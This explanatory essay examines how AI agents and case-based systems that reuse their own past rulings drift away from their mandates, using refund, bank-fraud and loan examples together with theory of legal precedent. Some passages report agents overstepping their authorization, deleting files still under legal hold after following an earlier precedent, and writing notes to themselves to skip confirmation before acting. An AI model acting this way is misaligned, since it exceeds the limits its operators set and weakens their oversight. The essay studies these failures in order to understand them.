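# Drift in AI systems that treat their own earlier decisions as precedent

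## What precedent and drift mean for an AI system

Some AI systems keep a record of their decisions and consult it when a new case comes in. A language model that handles complaints, expense claims or content moderation can look up similar past cases and use its earlier answers as a guide. This tends to make its decisions more uniform, but it can also carry a mistake or a small act of leniency into later decisions. The system's practice can then change even though nobody has changed its instructions, which is one form of what engineers call drift.

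An online shop might leave refunds to a customer-service agent, a language model that reads requests, looks things up and issues payments on its own. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and after that only in exceptional circumstances. One customer writes on day 33 and explains that a neighbour had kept the parcel for a week. The agent could reasonably approve or refuse the request. It pays, and stores the request with its decision. A second customer then writes on day 36, having been away on holiday, which is a weaker reason. The agent's search returns the day-33 refund as the closest match, and the agent pays again. When a third customer writes on day 41 and gives no particular reason, the record already contains two late refunds.

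In symbols, with t counting the cases:

dₜ = f(xₜ, Hₜ)

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + (xₜ, dₜ)

xₜ is the case, Hₜ is the record at time t, and f is the process that turns them into a decision dₜ. The second line adds the case and its decision to the record, so the third decision depends on the first two. Without the second line, the system could still be wrong, but it would keep being wrong in the same way. A *ruling* is a decision that a system stores or learns in a form that can affect later decisions. A *precedent* is an earlier ruling that counts as a reason to decide a similar case the same way.

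*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a more general version of this loop, in which the agent sees only the part of its memory that a retrieval step selects, and the writing step can summarise, merge or delete entries as well as add them. At the shop, if the search returns three similar cases and one is an odd refund, that refund makes up a third of what the agent sees, even if its memory holds thousands of ordinary ones. An agent that has processed hundreds of returns may also condense them into a general rule about who qualifies, even though no manager wrote such a rule.

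The record can be stored in three places. A case-based reasoning system searches a *case base*, a store of past cases and their solutions, and reuses or adapts the solution of a close match. An agent built on a language model has a *memory*, an external store of past tasks, actions, outcomes or lessons, and adds the relevant entries to the text the model reads. When developers train a model to agree with its own earlier answers, the record is stored in the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, which contain no separate entry for any one ruling.

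### Precedent in law, and in a language model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* sets out the legal terms for what a later judge can do with an earlier decision in common-law systems such as those of England and the United States. A judge *follows* a precedent when the new case is the same as the old one in all relevant respects. What counts as relevant depends on the *ratio*, the ruling for which the earlier case is an authority, together with the facts it rests on. For the day-33 refund, the ratio might be "late request, and the delay was outside the customer's control". If the new case falls outside the ratio but resembles the old one, the judge can still argue by *analogy*, which never binds and is weighed with all the other considerations.

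*Distinguishing* means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs in a relevant way. The shop's agent could have reasoned that the first customer did not have the parcel, while the second went on holiday. Common law requires the narrower ruling to keep the factors in the old ratio and still support the result of the old case. A judge may not rely on a fact that was already present in the first case, because that would imply that the first decision was wrong. *Overruling* means openly declaring the earlier decision wrong and withdrawing it as a precedent for later cases. Only some courts have the power to overrule, and the others must either follow the precedent or distinguish it.

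Precedents also differ in force. A binding precedent obliges a later court to follow it even if that court thinks it mistaken. An informative precedent is only evidence about the right answer, and its weight depends on the care and information behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that individuals normally treat their own past decisions as informative, using them as a short cut until they begin to doubt them. If either answer to the day-33 request was permissible, fairness gives the next customer in the same position a decent claim to the same treatment, but if the refund was an error, fairness gives no reason to repeat it. Predictability is a better argument for sometimes standing by a mistake, because people can plan around a practice they can foresee.

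It is often hard to decide how broadly a ratio applies. In a well-known case, a manufacturer was liable to someone who fell ill from a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer, and the ruling might cover beverages, consumables, or any article that can injure if its maker is careless. An agent faces the same choice when it writes a note to itself. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compares the situations in which the original interaction warrants the lesson with the situations that the note covers. A note overgeneralizes if it covers situations in which the lesson isn't warranted. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent during a routine clean-up that there is no need to check, and the agent notes that it should not ask for confirmation before taking actions. Even when a note is well worded, the agent can later apply it outside its stated scope.

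When a language model retrieves the day-33 refund and pays again, it may be following a precedent or only imitating one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares models to judges because both draw on the structure of past decisions, which constrains what they can produce. The comparison holds for the influence of past decisions but is much weaker for reasoning. Following a precedent includes checking that the two cases are relevantly the same. Imitation looks like following only because the results agree; it copies the outcome of a similar case without checking whether the differences matter or whether the earlier ruling was wrong.

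In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), small models decided, item by item, whether to carry out requests such as deleting files. After correctly deleting a file whose legal hold had ended, a model became more likely to delete a later file that was still under a hold. All 13 models moved in this direction, some only slightly. When the researchers wrote each item's status beside it, most of the effect disappeared. The models could apply the rule when the difference was stated, which suggests that they had repeated the earlier action without checking for one. Because the first deletion was correct, an audit looking for the first mistake would have found nothing before the violation itself.

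An earlier answer can influence a model's answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) put a "Yes" or a "No" into a model's own previous turn, as its answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked something else about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that word, and nothing in them called for consistency. Across 22 open-weight models, the first answer shifted the second up or down, depending on the pair of questions. Removing one direction in the model's internal activity left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left most of it.

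In legal terms, such an answer is neither binding nor informative, since nobody has given it any status. A designer can label past cases as advisory, but the label does not determine how they affect later decisions. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that recorded outcomes moved borderline refund decisions even under an instruction to apply the written criteria. For an AI system, then, "counts as a reason" has to be defined by effect. A ruling acts as a precedent if its presence makes the same answer more likely in a similar case.

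### What counts as drift

*Drift* is a cumulative change in how a system decides the same cases, caused by its own accumulated rulings and not by a deliberate change of rule. Let pₜ(x) be the probability that the agent refunds request x when its record is Hₜ. Under drift, pₜ(x) moves while x stays exactly as it was. To check the cause, one can put x to the present system twice, once with the full record and once without the system's own rulings. If the old answer returns in the second run, the rulings were responsible. (For a model that carries its rulings in its weights, the comparison needs a copy from before the training.)

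Drift is cumulative, meaning that each change builds on earlier change, so a single ruling that changes the outcome of a single later case does not count. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple bound for stored knowledge. If each rewriting of memory adds an error of at most ε, then T rewritings add at most T × ε. The actual total may be lower, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

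Other writers use "drift" more broadly. Lam and colleagues describe semantic drift, in which repeated summarising distorts a stored fact, so that a liking for mildly spicy food becomes a love of very spicy food. They also describe procedural drift, in which an agent repeats a clumsy workaround until it becomes routine, and goal drift, in which accumulated bias in memory pulls behaviour away from the original instructions. Goal drift is closest to the sense used here, and semantic drift can contribute to it. For example, "refunded late because a neighbour had the parcel" may be shortened to "refunds late requests". *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the term for a general decline in agents' behaviour over long interactions. Its figures, such as a median of 73 interactions before the decline becomes detectable, come from a simulation, not from systems in use.

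Several other things look like drift from outside, most commonly plain inconsistency. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently on two runs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this drift too, but an agent that grants a given request four times in ten in both January and June has not drifted. Repeated runs distinguish inconsistency from drift. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which examines agents that overstep their permissions in multi-step tasks, ran its tests four times and found that the rate of overstepping varied very little, with a standard deviation below 0.02 for every model. Chance is unlikely to explain these results. However, the repeated runs don't establish the cause, since an agent can overstep consistently from its first day, before it has any earlier decisions to follow.

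The world can also change around the system. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the standard definitions of two such changes. In data drift, the mix of incoming cases changes, P_prod(x) ≠ P_train(x), where "prod" stands for the system in use and "train" for its training data. If more customers write in with good excuses, the refund rate rises even though the agent treats each request as before. In concept drift, the relation between a case and its answer changes, P_prod(y | x) ≠ P_train(y | x). If a new consumer law takes effect, the same request deserves a different answer. Neither kind of drift involves the agent's own rulings. The provider may also replace the underlying model, which changes f but not the record. Running the old model on the new record, and the new model on the old one, helps separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new record.

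Learning is harder to separate from drift because it can use the same memory. If the agent also stores a supervisor's correction, or the courier's proof that a parcel arrived late, that information comes from outside the loop, and a change that follows from it is learning in the ordinary sense. A pair (xₜ, dₜ) alone shows what the agent did but not whether it was right. Some systems become more accurate from their own answers alone, and that change still fits the definition of drift even though it is an improvement.

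### Lock-in and path dependence

Drift is movement, whereas *lock-in* is the state in which an early answer has become practically irreversible. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model how lock-in can arise between people and a language model. One AI adviser and N − 1 users all estimate an unknown quantity. The adviser gives weight λ₁ to the users' beliefs, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the adviser's. The users treat the adviser's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so they count those views twice. The estimates converge on the truth with probability 1 if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just over 0.1.

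The theorem concerns a crowd of people who consult a machine, so its threshold does not apply to a single agent that consults only its own files, but the same double counting occurs. The shop's second late refund happened because of the first, yet the record lists the two as separate instances.

Lock-in can occur without earlier drift. *CaliMem* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that wrote an overbroad conclusion about one technique into its memory, read it before every later decision, and never went back to the technique. The agent's conclusion did not change after it was first recorded. Drift can also continue for a long time without settling.

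*Path dependence* means that the final pattern of decisions depends on the order in which cases arrive. If the day-41 request had come first, when the record was empty, the agent would have refused it and stored the refusal. It might then have refused the day-36 customer as well. The same requests would have left the shop with a different practice.

In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) distinguishes processes in which the order of past outcomes matters from those in which only the set of outcomes matters. He calls the latter "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path". His example is the Polya urn, which starts with one maroon ball and one brown, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. After three maroon draws and one brown, the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown, so the chance of drawing maroon next is two in three, whatever the order of the earlier draws. The long-run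 share of maroon can still settle at any value. A retrieval system that ignores dates resembles the urn because its next decision depends on what the record contains, not the order of its entries. The order in which cases arrive still matters, because each ruling depends on those already stored.

The effect of history can also fade over time. In another of Page's urns, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, and the shares always return to half and half. A shop that becomes stricter after every expensive month might behave the same way.

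### Some hard cases

The definition gives usable answers in most awkward situations, though not always comfortable ones.

- A manager tells the agent to be generous in December and to stop on 1 January. The December refunds follow a deliberate change of rule, so they are not drift. If the agent is still paying out in February because those refunds keep turning up as precedents, that is drift.
- Human clerks write to the same store, and the agent becomes lenient by copying them. The mechanism is identical, but the rulings are not the agent's own. It turns into drift once the agent's copies start to feed further copies.
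- The provider trains a new model on last year's transcripts, which include the agent's own refunds. This looks like an ordinary update. To the extent that those refunds caused the new leniency, it is drift through the weights, and the shop would struggle to tell.
- At first the agent grants about half of all day-35 requests, more or less at random. After a year its record has made it predictable: it always grants those with one kind of excuse and always refuses the rest. The overall refund rate has not changed at all. This is still drift, because the odds for each individual request have moved.
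- One correct refund leads to one wrong refund, and the effect goes no further. That is a precedent at work, and at most a first step towards drift.

### Three standards for judging a change

A system's decisions can change without getting worse. One can judge the change against the original rule, as its authors wrote and meant it; against what the overseers, the people responsible for the system, would say now if they saw the case; or against the correct answer. A correct answer exists where a fact or a law settles the matter, but some cases have none. The phrase "exceptional circumstances", for example, leaves room for requests where either a refund or a refusal is permissible.

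Lam and colleagues also work with three reference points: a set of protected core facts, an unalterable log of raw observations, and an ideal truth that the memory should approach. These suit a memory of facts but leave out the overseers' present view, which matters a good deal for discretionary decisions because people change their minds without rewriting the policy. The overseers' view can also drift, since managers who see late refunds approved every week may come to think of them as normal.

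The standards can disagree about a single request. Suppose a customer reports on day 41 that a blender's motor has burned out. The original policy rules out a refund because the shop's managers never regarded a breakdown as exceptional. The managers have since softened and would offer store credit if asked today. Suppose also that national law entitles the buyer of a faulty appliance to a full refund for 60 days. In January the agent refuses such requests, but by June, after a run of late refunds, it pays in full. The agent has got worse by the original policy, and has gone from too strict to too generous by the managers' present view. It was wrong under the law in January and is right in June, but only by luck, because the precedents that moved it concern a neighbour and a holiday and would equally support a refund for a blender that works.

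## How following precedent can move a rule

The shop's agent became more lenient because it copied earlier refunds without checking how the new requests differed from the old ones. More careful reasoning might not have prevented this, because a decision-maker that examines every difference and never contradicts an earlier ruling can still move its rule by following precedent. A model from artificial intelligence and law shows at which step this happens.

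### The reason model

The philosopher John Horty developed the *reason model* of precedent, which Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, restate in a compact form. A case is a set of *factors*, relevant facts that each favour one side. The decision-maker chooses an outcome and gives a reason for it, which consists of some or all of the factors on the winning side. Let R be that reason and O the opposing factors present in the case. The decision then ranks a reason Y above an opposing reason Z whenever

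R ⊆ Y and Z ⊆ O

So R outranks all the factors that stood against it in that case, and any subset of them. R combined with more factors on the same side outranks them too. The number of factors on each side doesn't matter, since one weighty factor can outrank several slight ones.

A case base is inconsistent if it ranks Y above Z and also Z above Y. Respecting precedent means avoiding this. If only one outcome keeps the case base consistent, the decision-maker must choose it. If both do, the decision-maker may choose either. In Liu and colleagues' trade-secrets example, a company loses because it obtained a secret by deception, even though the owner had told outsiders and the information was available elsewhere. If a later company uses the same deception and its only defence is that the information was available elsewhere, it must lose too.

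The reason model constrains later courts less than the strictest form of the *rule model* and more than the *result model*. In the strictest rule model, the first court lays down a general rule that governs every case it covers until a court with the power to do so overrules it. The result model leaves out the court's stated reason and ranks only the complete set of factors that favored the winning side, so a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for that side. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) reconciles the reason model with the traditional view that precedents establish rules, provided that those rules allow exceptions.

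### A worked example

Suppose a bank's system can block a payment that looks like fraud. Two factors favour blocking and two count against it:

- a: the request came from a device the customer had never used
- b: the amount is far above what the customer usually sends
- x: the customer confirmed the payment by text message
- y: the customer has paid the same recipient before

The first payment has a, b and x. The system blocks it and gives the new device and the large amount as its reason, so {a, b} now outranks {x}.

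The second payment has a, b, x and y. The first ruling doesn't settle it, because the first recipient was a stranger. The system may distinguish the earlier case and allow the payment, but it would have to cite y, alone or with x. Citing only the text message would rank {x} above {a, b} and contradict the first ruling. The system may also follow the earlier case and block the payment. Suppose it does, again because of {a, b}. From then on, {a, b} outranks {x, y}, and the system can't use y to distinguish a later payment unless some further factor comes with it.

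The table shows what precedent requires when a and b are both present. Factor z is any new fact in the customer's favor, such as a call last week to tell the bank about a new phone.

| Factors against blocking | After the first payment | If the system blocks the second | If it allows the second, citing x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | block | block | block |
| y | free | block | free |
| x and y | free | block | allow |
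| x, y and z | free | free | allow |

The second row of the table matters most. The system must now block a payment to a familiar recipient without a text confirmation, even though no such payment has ever come up. The three possible factors against blocking, x, y and z, give eight combinations, including the one with no factors. The first ruling settles two of these, and blocking the second payment brings the total to four. Blocking a payment despite all three factors would settle all eight.

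Horty and Bench-Capon say that following a precedent rule can change the law, just as distinguishing it can, a point they credit to the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. Under the strict rule model, the second payment would have changed nothing, since the system would only have applied the rule "block if a and b". Under the reason model, the stated reason is also the same both times, but it now outranks more than it did, a change that an audit of the stated reasons alone would miss.

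Horty and Bench-Capon disagree with Lamond about how much following a precedent changes a rule. On Lamond's account, it adds to a list of individual facts that are too weak to defeat the rule. Horty and Bench-Capon rank sets of factors instead. If the system had blocked one payment despite x and another despite y, both facts would be on Lamond's list. On Horty and Bench-Capon's account, the system could still decide either way on a payment with both x and y, because the two together may be strong enough to defeat the rule and no earlier ruling would have weighed them together against {a, b}.

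The first case did not force the system to block the second payment. The system was free to decide either way, and it may have blocked the payment only because the first case was the closest match on file. Precedent then made that choice binding in later cases. *Philosophical Foundations of Precedent* (Endicott, Kristjánsson and Lewis, 2023) describes a puzzle about precedent. If yesterday's decision was right, the reasons behind it are enough to settle today's case, and if it was wrong, today's court should depart from it. A precedent would then make a difference only when it was mistaken. The puzzle does not apply to the bank's second payment, because either outcome was permissible and so the ruling changes later cases without anyone having made a mistake.

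A ruling also constrains later decisions less when its reason cites more factors, as Horty and Bench-Capon point out. If the first payment had also come in at three in the morning, and the system had cited the hour along with a and b, the ruling would not have bound it on daytime payments. If it had cited only the new device, it would have had to block even a small new-device payment that the customer had confirmed by text. An agent that shortens its reasons when it writes them down can therefore extend its rulings without deciding a new case.

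### When a required decision changes the law

Under the reason model, a decision that earlier rulings already require adds nothing to the ranking, as long as the system gives the same reason. The opposing factors in the new case all belong to O, the set of opposing factors in the earlier case, so the ranking already contained every comparison that follows from the decision. The ranking changes only when earlier rulings leave the outcome open or the system gives a shorter version of the earlier reason.

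Some case-based systems can lose existing conclusions when they add one of their own conclusions to their case base. Such systems are not *cautiously monotonic*. In *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021) prove that this is true of a method that treats past cases as arguments. In this method, a more specific case attacks a less specific one with the opposite outcome, and a default outcome stands unless some undefeated case counts against it.

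A variation on the bank example shows how the method can fail. The system allows payments by default. It has blocked a payment from a new device, but allowed one from a new device when the customer had called ahead. It has blocked a payment abroad, but allowed one when the customer was travelling in that country. Now Anna sends money abroad from a new device. She has called ahead but is not travelling, so the system blocks the payment. Ben's payment is the same except that he is also travelling in the destination country. The system would allow it because it has a precedent for setting aside each objection.

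If the system stores Anna's result before it reaches Ben, his outcome changes. Her case is a block and is more specific than the precedent about calling ahead, so it defeats that precedent whenever all her factors are present, as they are in Ben's case. The objection to his new device then applies again, and the system blocks his payment. It has no new information about Ben, and it decided Anna's case exactly as the existing cases required. Paulino-Passos and Toni construct a variant that provably avoids this effect, which amounts to running the original method on a restricted part of the case base. A designer can thus prevent a system's required conclusions from changing its other conclusions, but this does not address free choices.

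### The argument that small extensions widen a mandate

Legal theorists have long worried about where a series of precedents may lead. The volume edited by Endicott and colleagues contains a chapter by Adam Rigoni on "legal creep" and another by Katharina Stevens on precedent and slippery slopes. For an AI system with a limited mandate, such as paying late refunds only in exceptional circumstances, the worry can take the form of an argument with five premises:

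1. The system decides similar cases alike.
2. Similarity is not transitive. A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, although A does not resemble C.
3. Cases arrive in chains, each a little beyond the one before.
4. The system records its extensions and seldom withdraws them.
5. Extensions outnumber contractions.

If all five hold, the system will eventually act in cases far outside its original mandate, although no single step was large.

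It is doubtful that precedent requires similar cases to be decided alike, since similarity alone supports only a non-binding analogy. Endicott and colleagues start by observing that nobody has a general reason to do today what they did yesterday. In the reason model, one new factor favoring the side that lost the earlier case is enough to free the decision-maker from the precedent. But the argument that following precedent can move a rule depends only on a tendency to decide similar cases alike, and the small models that deleted files under a legal hold showed that tendency.

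Resemblance is not transitive. Suppose the shop's agent treats two requests as alike if they are at most five days apart. A request on day 36 is then like one on day 33, and a request on day 41 is like one on day 36, but days 33 and 41 are eight days apart, so those requests are not alike. However, a system need not reason by resemblance to its latest ruling. The result model relies on the relation "at least as strong for the winning side", which is transitive, so a chain of such comparisons never leads to a weaker case than the first. An agent could also compare each request only with the examples its managers approved, and it would then refuse the request on day 41. How far a system can drift through a chain of precedents depends on whether its search returns its own extensions of the rule as readily as the original cases.

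Requests may not arrive in a chain, each slightly later than the last. If a day-60 request comes straight after the day-33 refund, the agent will probably refuse it, and that refusal becomes a precedent for refusing on day 55. A busy shop will receive requests for nearly every day between 33 and 60, but these will produce close precedents for refusing refunds as well as for granting them. A chain is more likely if customers react to the shop's decisions. Customers who hear that the shop accepted a request on day 36 may try on day 40, so that requests cluster just beyond the last extension.

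Courts have many ways to withdraw or limit a ruling. Endicott and colleagues list overruling, distinguishing, and a rule that a decision has no force if the court would certainly have decided differently had someone pointed out its legal error. Some legal systems treat precedents as merely persuasive, and a legislature can usually change court-made law. Deleting an entry from an agent's memory is easier than any of these, but someone has to find the entry first, and deleting the day-33 refund would leave the two refunds that were based on it. Keeping every decision doesn't by itself push a rule in either direction, because the system keeps its refusals as well as its payments.

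The argument therefore depends on extensions outnumbering contractions, and nothing in the logic of precedent supports that premise. The bank's system could have allowed the second payment, and that ruling would have been just as consistent and binding as the block. Whether a mandate tends to widen depends instead on who notices each kind of mistake. Customers who don't get a refund complain, while customers who get one they weren't entitled to usually keep quiet. User ratings can have the same effect if an agent keeps the answers that people rate highly. For a system that blocks payments, complaints may narrow the mandate instead, since honest customers complain about blocks, though victims of fraud also complain about payments that went through.

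### Widening and wandering

*Directional drift* tends to move a system's decisions one way, for instance towards more refunds, while *directionless drift* changes them without favouring either direction.

Take the latest day on which the shop's agent pays, and call it the boundary. Suppose that each borderline ruling moves the boundary by δ days, later with probability q and earlier with probability 1 − q, independently of the others. After n such rulings, the expected movement and its standard deviation are

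mean = nδ(2q − 1)

standard deviation = 2δ√(nq(1 − q))

If extensions and contractions are equally likely (q = 0.5), the expected movement is zero however long the agent runs, but the spread still grows. With steps of one day, the standard deviation after 100 rulings is 10 days. About 18% of such agents will have moved their boundary at least ten days later, and about 18% at least ten days earlier. With q = 0.6, the expected movement after 100 rulings is 20 days, with a standard deviation of 9.8 days. A modest bias in single rulings dominates in the long run, because its effect grows in proportion to n and the random part grows only with √n.

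One agent becoming ten days more generous does not show that precedent widens mandates, because the same shift can happen without any bias. Copies of the agent that keep separate records would give better evidence. Most of them would move the same way if the drift were directional, whereas directionless drift would scatter them in both directions.

The calculation assumes that a system can go back on its earlier rulings. A perfectly consistent follower of the reason model could not wander like this, because every combination of factors it had settled would stay settled. It would decide the open cases one by one, some for each side, which would still be drift because the odds for individual requests would change. Large collections of real cases are seldom this consistent. Horty and Bench-Capon cite work showing that people can rarely find a theory that explains every case in a substantial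 case base.

### Evidence and theory from courts

American state courts come close to the experiment with separate copies. They inherited similar law and faced similar disputes, and each state built up its own precedents. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), Niblett, Posner and Shleifer collected all the state appellate decisions they could find from 1970 to 2005 that applied the economic loss rule to construction disputes, 461 in total. The rule limits claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. If a builder installs windows badly and rain comes in, the owner can sue in tort for ruined furniture but not for the cost of refitting the windows, because that loss is purely economic and belongs under the contract.

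Niblett and colleagues read each decision and recorded whether the court made an exception to the rule, and on what ground. This avoided relying on the share of cases plaintiffs win, which depends heavily on which disputes the parties settle. They separated exceptions that most states recognise, such as fraud, from idiosyncratic ones that only a few accept, such as confining the rule to commercial plaintiffs. If the law were converging on either the strict rule or the rule with its usual exceptions, idiosyncratic exceptions should have become rarer.

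State law on the economic loss rule showed some tendency to converge during the first 25 years studied, but in the last decade courts increasingly created idiosyncratic exceptions. Adherence to the rule grew in some states and shrank in others, and courts reached contradictory results in cases that looked nearly identical. If the rule tended to grow or erode under its own precedents, the states should have moved in the same direction. Their divergence looks like directionless drift, and it counts against the idea that a line of precedents has a built-in tendency to expand.

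The study can't show how much of the movement came from precedent itself. Niblett and colleagues found that the law also responded to which claims plaintiffs chose to bring, to the relative economic power of the parties, and to federal decisions that did not bind the state courts. The doctrine they studied lies on the disputed border between contract and tort, and they expect less controversial doctrines to converge faster and more completely.

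*Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) shows how a rule can move irregularly even when judges make no mistakes. Its model arranges cases, such as different kinds of police search, along a line by their facts. Each point on the line has a true legal outcome, and a court should permit the search if the outcome is above zero and exclude the evidence if it is below. The outcomes follow a Brownian motion, a jagged random path with a known average slope, so similar cases usually have similar outcomes but sometimes don't. A high court discovers the true outcome of any case it hears. Lower courts estimate the rest, in effect by drawing straight lines between the nearest precedents.

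Which case the high court should hear next depends on the earlier cases and their outcomes. The path of the law therefore depends on its history and follows no regular sequence. Callander and Clark measure the complexity of doctrine by the number of cut-points, the places on the line where the right answer switches between permitting and excluding. A new precedent can raise this number or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Suppose the high court hears a case between two precedents that both permit the search. Usually it permits this search too, and the lower courts carry on as before. If it finds the search unreasonable, it creates an exception with a cut-point on each side, and complexity rises by two.

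This one-way growth in complexity does not imply a one-way growth in police power. An exception can forbid searches that were permitted or permit searches that were forbidden, so doctrine can become steadily more complicated while the total amount of permission stays roughly the same.

The precedents in this model are also more reliable than anything in an agent's own files, because the high court learns the truth about each case it hears. If a lower court could store its own estimate as a precedent, the line between the neighbouring cases would not move, because the estimate already lies on it. But later courts would treat the guess as a known point and stop doubting it.

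Niblett and colleagues trace several versions of a more hopeful view, that gradual change tends to improve the law. Paul Rubin and George Priest argued separately in 1977 that inefficient rules lead to costly outcomes, so people challenge them more often, and efficient rules survive even if judges aren't looking for them. In 2007, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer argued that when a court distinguishes an earlier case instead of overruling it, it keeps the knowledge in the old ruling and adds what it learned from the new dispute. On their account, the law becomes more refined and efficient on average, although it may never become fully efficient.

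The construction cases are hard for this tradition to explain, since 35 years of litigation produced no settled rule, but they don't refute it. Niblett and colleagues accept that courts might be responding to facts that do not appear in the data, although that explanation is strained when nearly identical cases received opposite rulings. The disagreement depends largely on whether later cases bring in new information and whether bad rulings attract more challenges than good ones. A series of small changes can improve a rule if both conditions hold, but may accumulate without improving it if neither does.

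### How courts differ from a single AI system

Barber (2023), in *Why Precedent Works*, treats precedent as the capacity of one judge to constrain another, and finds this capacity hard to explain because the legal rules about precedent are often too vague to produce it. A single AI system has no second judge, and the system that follows a ruling is usually the one that made it, with the same blind spots. Endicott and colleagues observe that a legal system gains by making many judges act as one institution, because people then expect consistency from it. An agent that runs on one model starts with much of that unity, but without the disagreement that courts must overcome to achieve it.

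Disagreement among judges can be useful. Niblett and colleagues found unusually high rates of dissent when courts adopted exceptions that other states did not recognise, so an odd extension often came with a published objection. Differences among judges can also cancel out. If half of them lean towards plaintiffs and half towards defendants, q for the whole court may be close to 0.5. A model that leans slightly towards approval does so in every case, so a surplus of extensions is more likely than on a mixed bench.

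In court, someone also has a reason to point out how two cases differ. A lawyer for the bank's second customer would have insisted that the recipient was familiar, but the automated system had to find that distinction itself. At the shop, the customer argues for the refund and usually nobody argues against it. In most civil disputes, either side can appeal if it loses, so errors in both directions can reach a higher court. With an agent, people may complain about a wrongful refusal, but they seldom report a payment it shouldn't have made.

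Most court decisions never become binding precedent. Niblett and colleagues left out trial courts because their decisions do not bind later courts, and in Callander and Clark's model the lower courts apply precedents without creating any. An agent that stores every decision has no such filter, so its routine cases can guide later ones as much as its carefully considered ones. Courts also decide more slowly. The 461 construction decisions amount to about 13 a year for the whole United States, which left lawyers, scholars and legislatures time to object to a ruling before many others could build on it. A refund agent can make that many decisions in a morning, which leaves less time for anyone to object.

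## Case-based reasoning systems that store their own solutions

Engineers built systems that consult their own past decisions long before language models existed. *Case-based reasoning* grew out of Roger Schank's work in the early 1980s on how people recall earlier situations when they solve problems. The first case-based system, CYRUS, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. By 1991 General Dynamics' shipbuilding division was using a case-based system to choose and fit valves, and handled 20,000 problem cases in ten months.

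### The cycle and its weak point

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divided the process into four steps:

1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse the old solution, either by copying it or by adapting it to the new problem.
3. Revise the proposed solution, which means testing it and repairing it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to be useful later.

A system that estimates house prices might retrieve the most similar house on file, adjust the price for the difference in size, compare the estimate with the actual sale, and store the new house with its correct price. The *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) lists the same four steps for agents built on language models, including storing the new problem with its solution.

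The "retain" step feeds the system's solutions back into its later decisions by adding each solved case to the collection that the next retrieval will search. The "revise" step is meant to catch errors before then, and is normally the only step that brings in outside information about whether the solution was right. If the price system skips it, an estimate is stored with nothing to distinguish it from an actual sale.

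Aamodt and Plaza observed that a solution is usually evaluated outside the system, when someone tries it in the real world or asks a teacher, and that a medical treatment can take months to show its effect. The system may store the case in the meantime, but it has to mark the case as unevaluated, and the mark only helps if the retrieval step takes it into account.

Feedback also matters because some systems use it to learn which cases are similar. When a retrieved case leads to a good solution, the system gives more weight to the features that matched, and when the solution fails, it gives them less. A false report of success can therefore change both which cases the system stores and which ones it treats as similar.

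*Case Provenance* (Leake and Whitehead, 2007) describes relying on a system to learn how its solutions turned out as "the fallacy of feedback". Early researchers commonly assumed that stored cases were correct, because they expected the system to get this feedback. But users often don't provide it, and one help desk reported an average response rate below 8%. Designers of a new product may wait years for its faults to appear, and have to design other products in the meantime.

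Feedback can also be accurate but incomplete. CHEF, a program that planned recipes, could fix a bad interaction between two ingredients by cooking them separately. If it later replaced both with ingredients that don't interact, it would still cook them separately. The dish would turn out well, so the feedback would not reveal the wasted step.

### A lender that copies its nearest case

Leake and Whitehead illustrate the effect of missing feedback with an example in which a system decides loan applications by copying the decision in the most similar case on file. It starts with two cases, or *seeds*: a refusal for an applicant with an income of $40,000 and an approval for one with $125,000. Everyone asks for $20,000, so similarity depends only on income. Three people apply, with incomes of $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, and the system stores each decision before it makes the next.

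The table gives every distance in thousands of dollars, first for applicants in rising order of income and then for the same applicants in reverse.

| Applicant's income | To the $40,000 refusal | To the $125,000 approval | To the system's own rulings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rising order** | | | | |
| $60,000 | 20 | 65 | none yet | refuse |
| $80,000 | 40 | 45 | 20 (refusal at $60,000) | refuse |
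| $100,000 | 60 | 25 | 20 (refusal at $80,000), 40 (refusal at $60,000) | refuse |
| **Reverse order** | | | | |
| $100,000 | 60 | 25 | none yet | approve |
| $80,000 | 40 | 45 | 20 (approval at $100,000) | approve |
| $60,000 | 20 | 65 | 20 (approval at $80,000), 40 (approval at $100,000) | tie |

With the seeds alone, the system would refuse the $60,000 and $80,000 applicants and approve the $100,000 applicant, who is much closer to the approved seed than to the refused one. In rising order, it refuses all three, because its own refusal at $80,000 is closer to the $100,000 applicant than the approved seed is. In reverse order, it approves the $80,000 applicant, whom it would have refused with the seeds alone. Leake and Whitehead say that reversing the order has the reverse effect, but they don't discuss the $60,000 applicant, who is exactly as far from the refused seed as from the approval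 at $80,000. The outcome there depends on how the program breaks ties.

The line between refusal and approval always lies halfway between the highest refused income, r, and the lowest approved income, a:

boundary = (r + a) / 2

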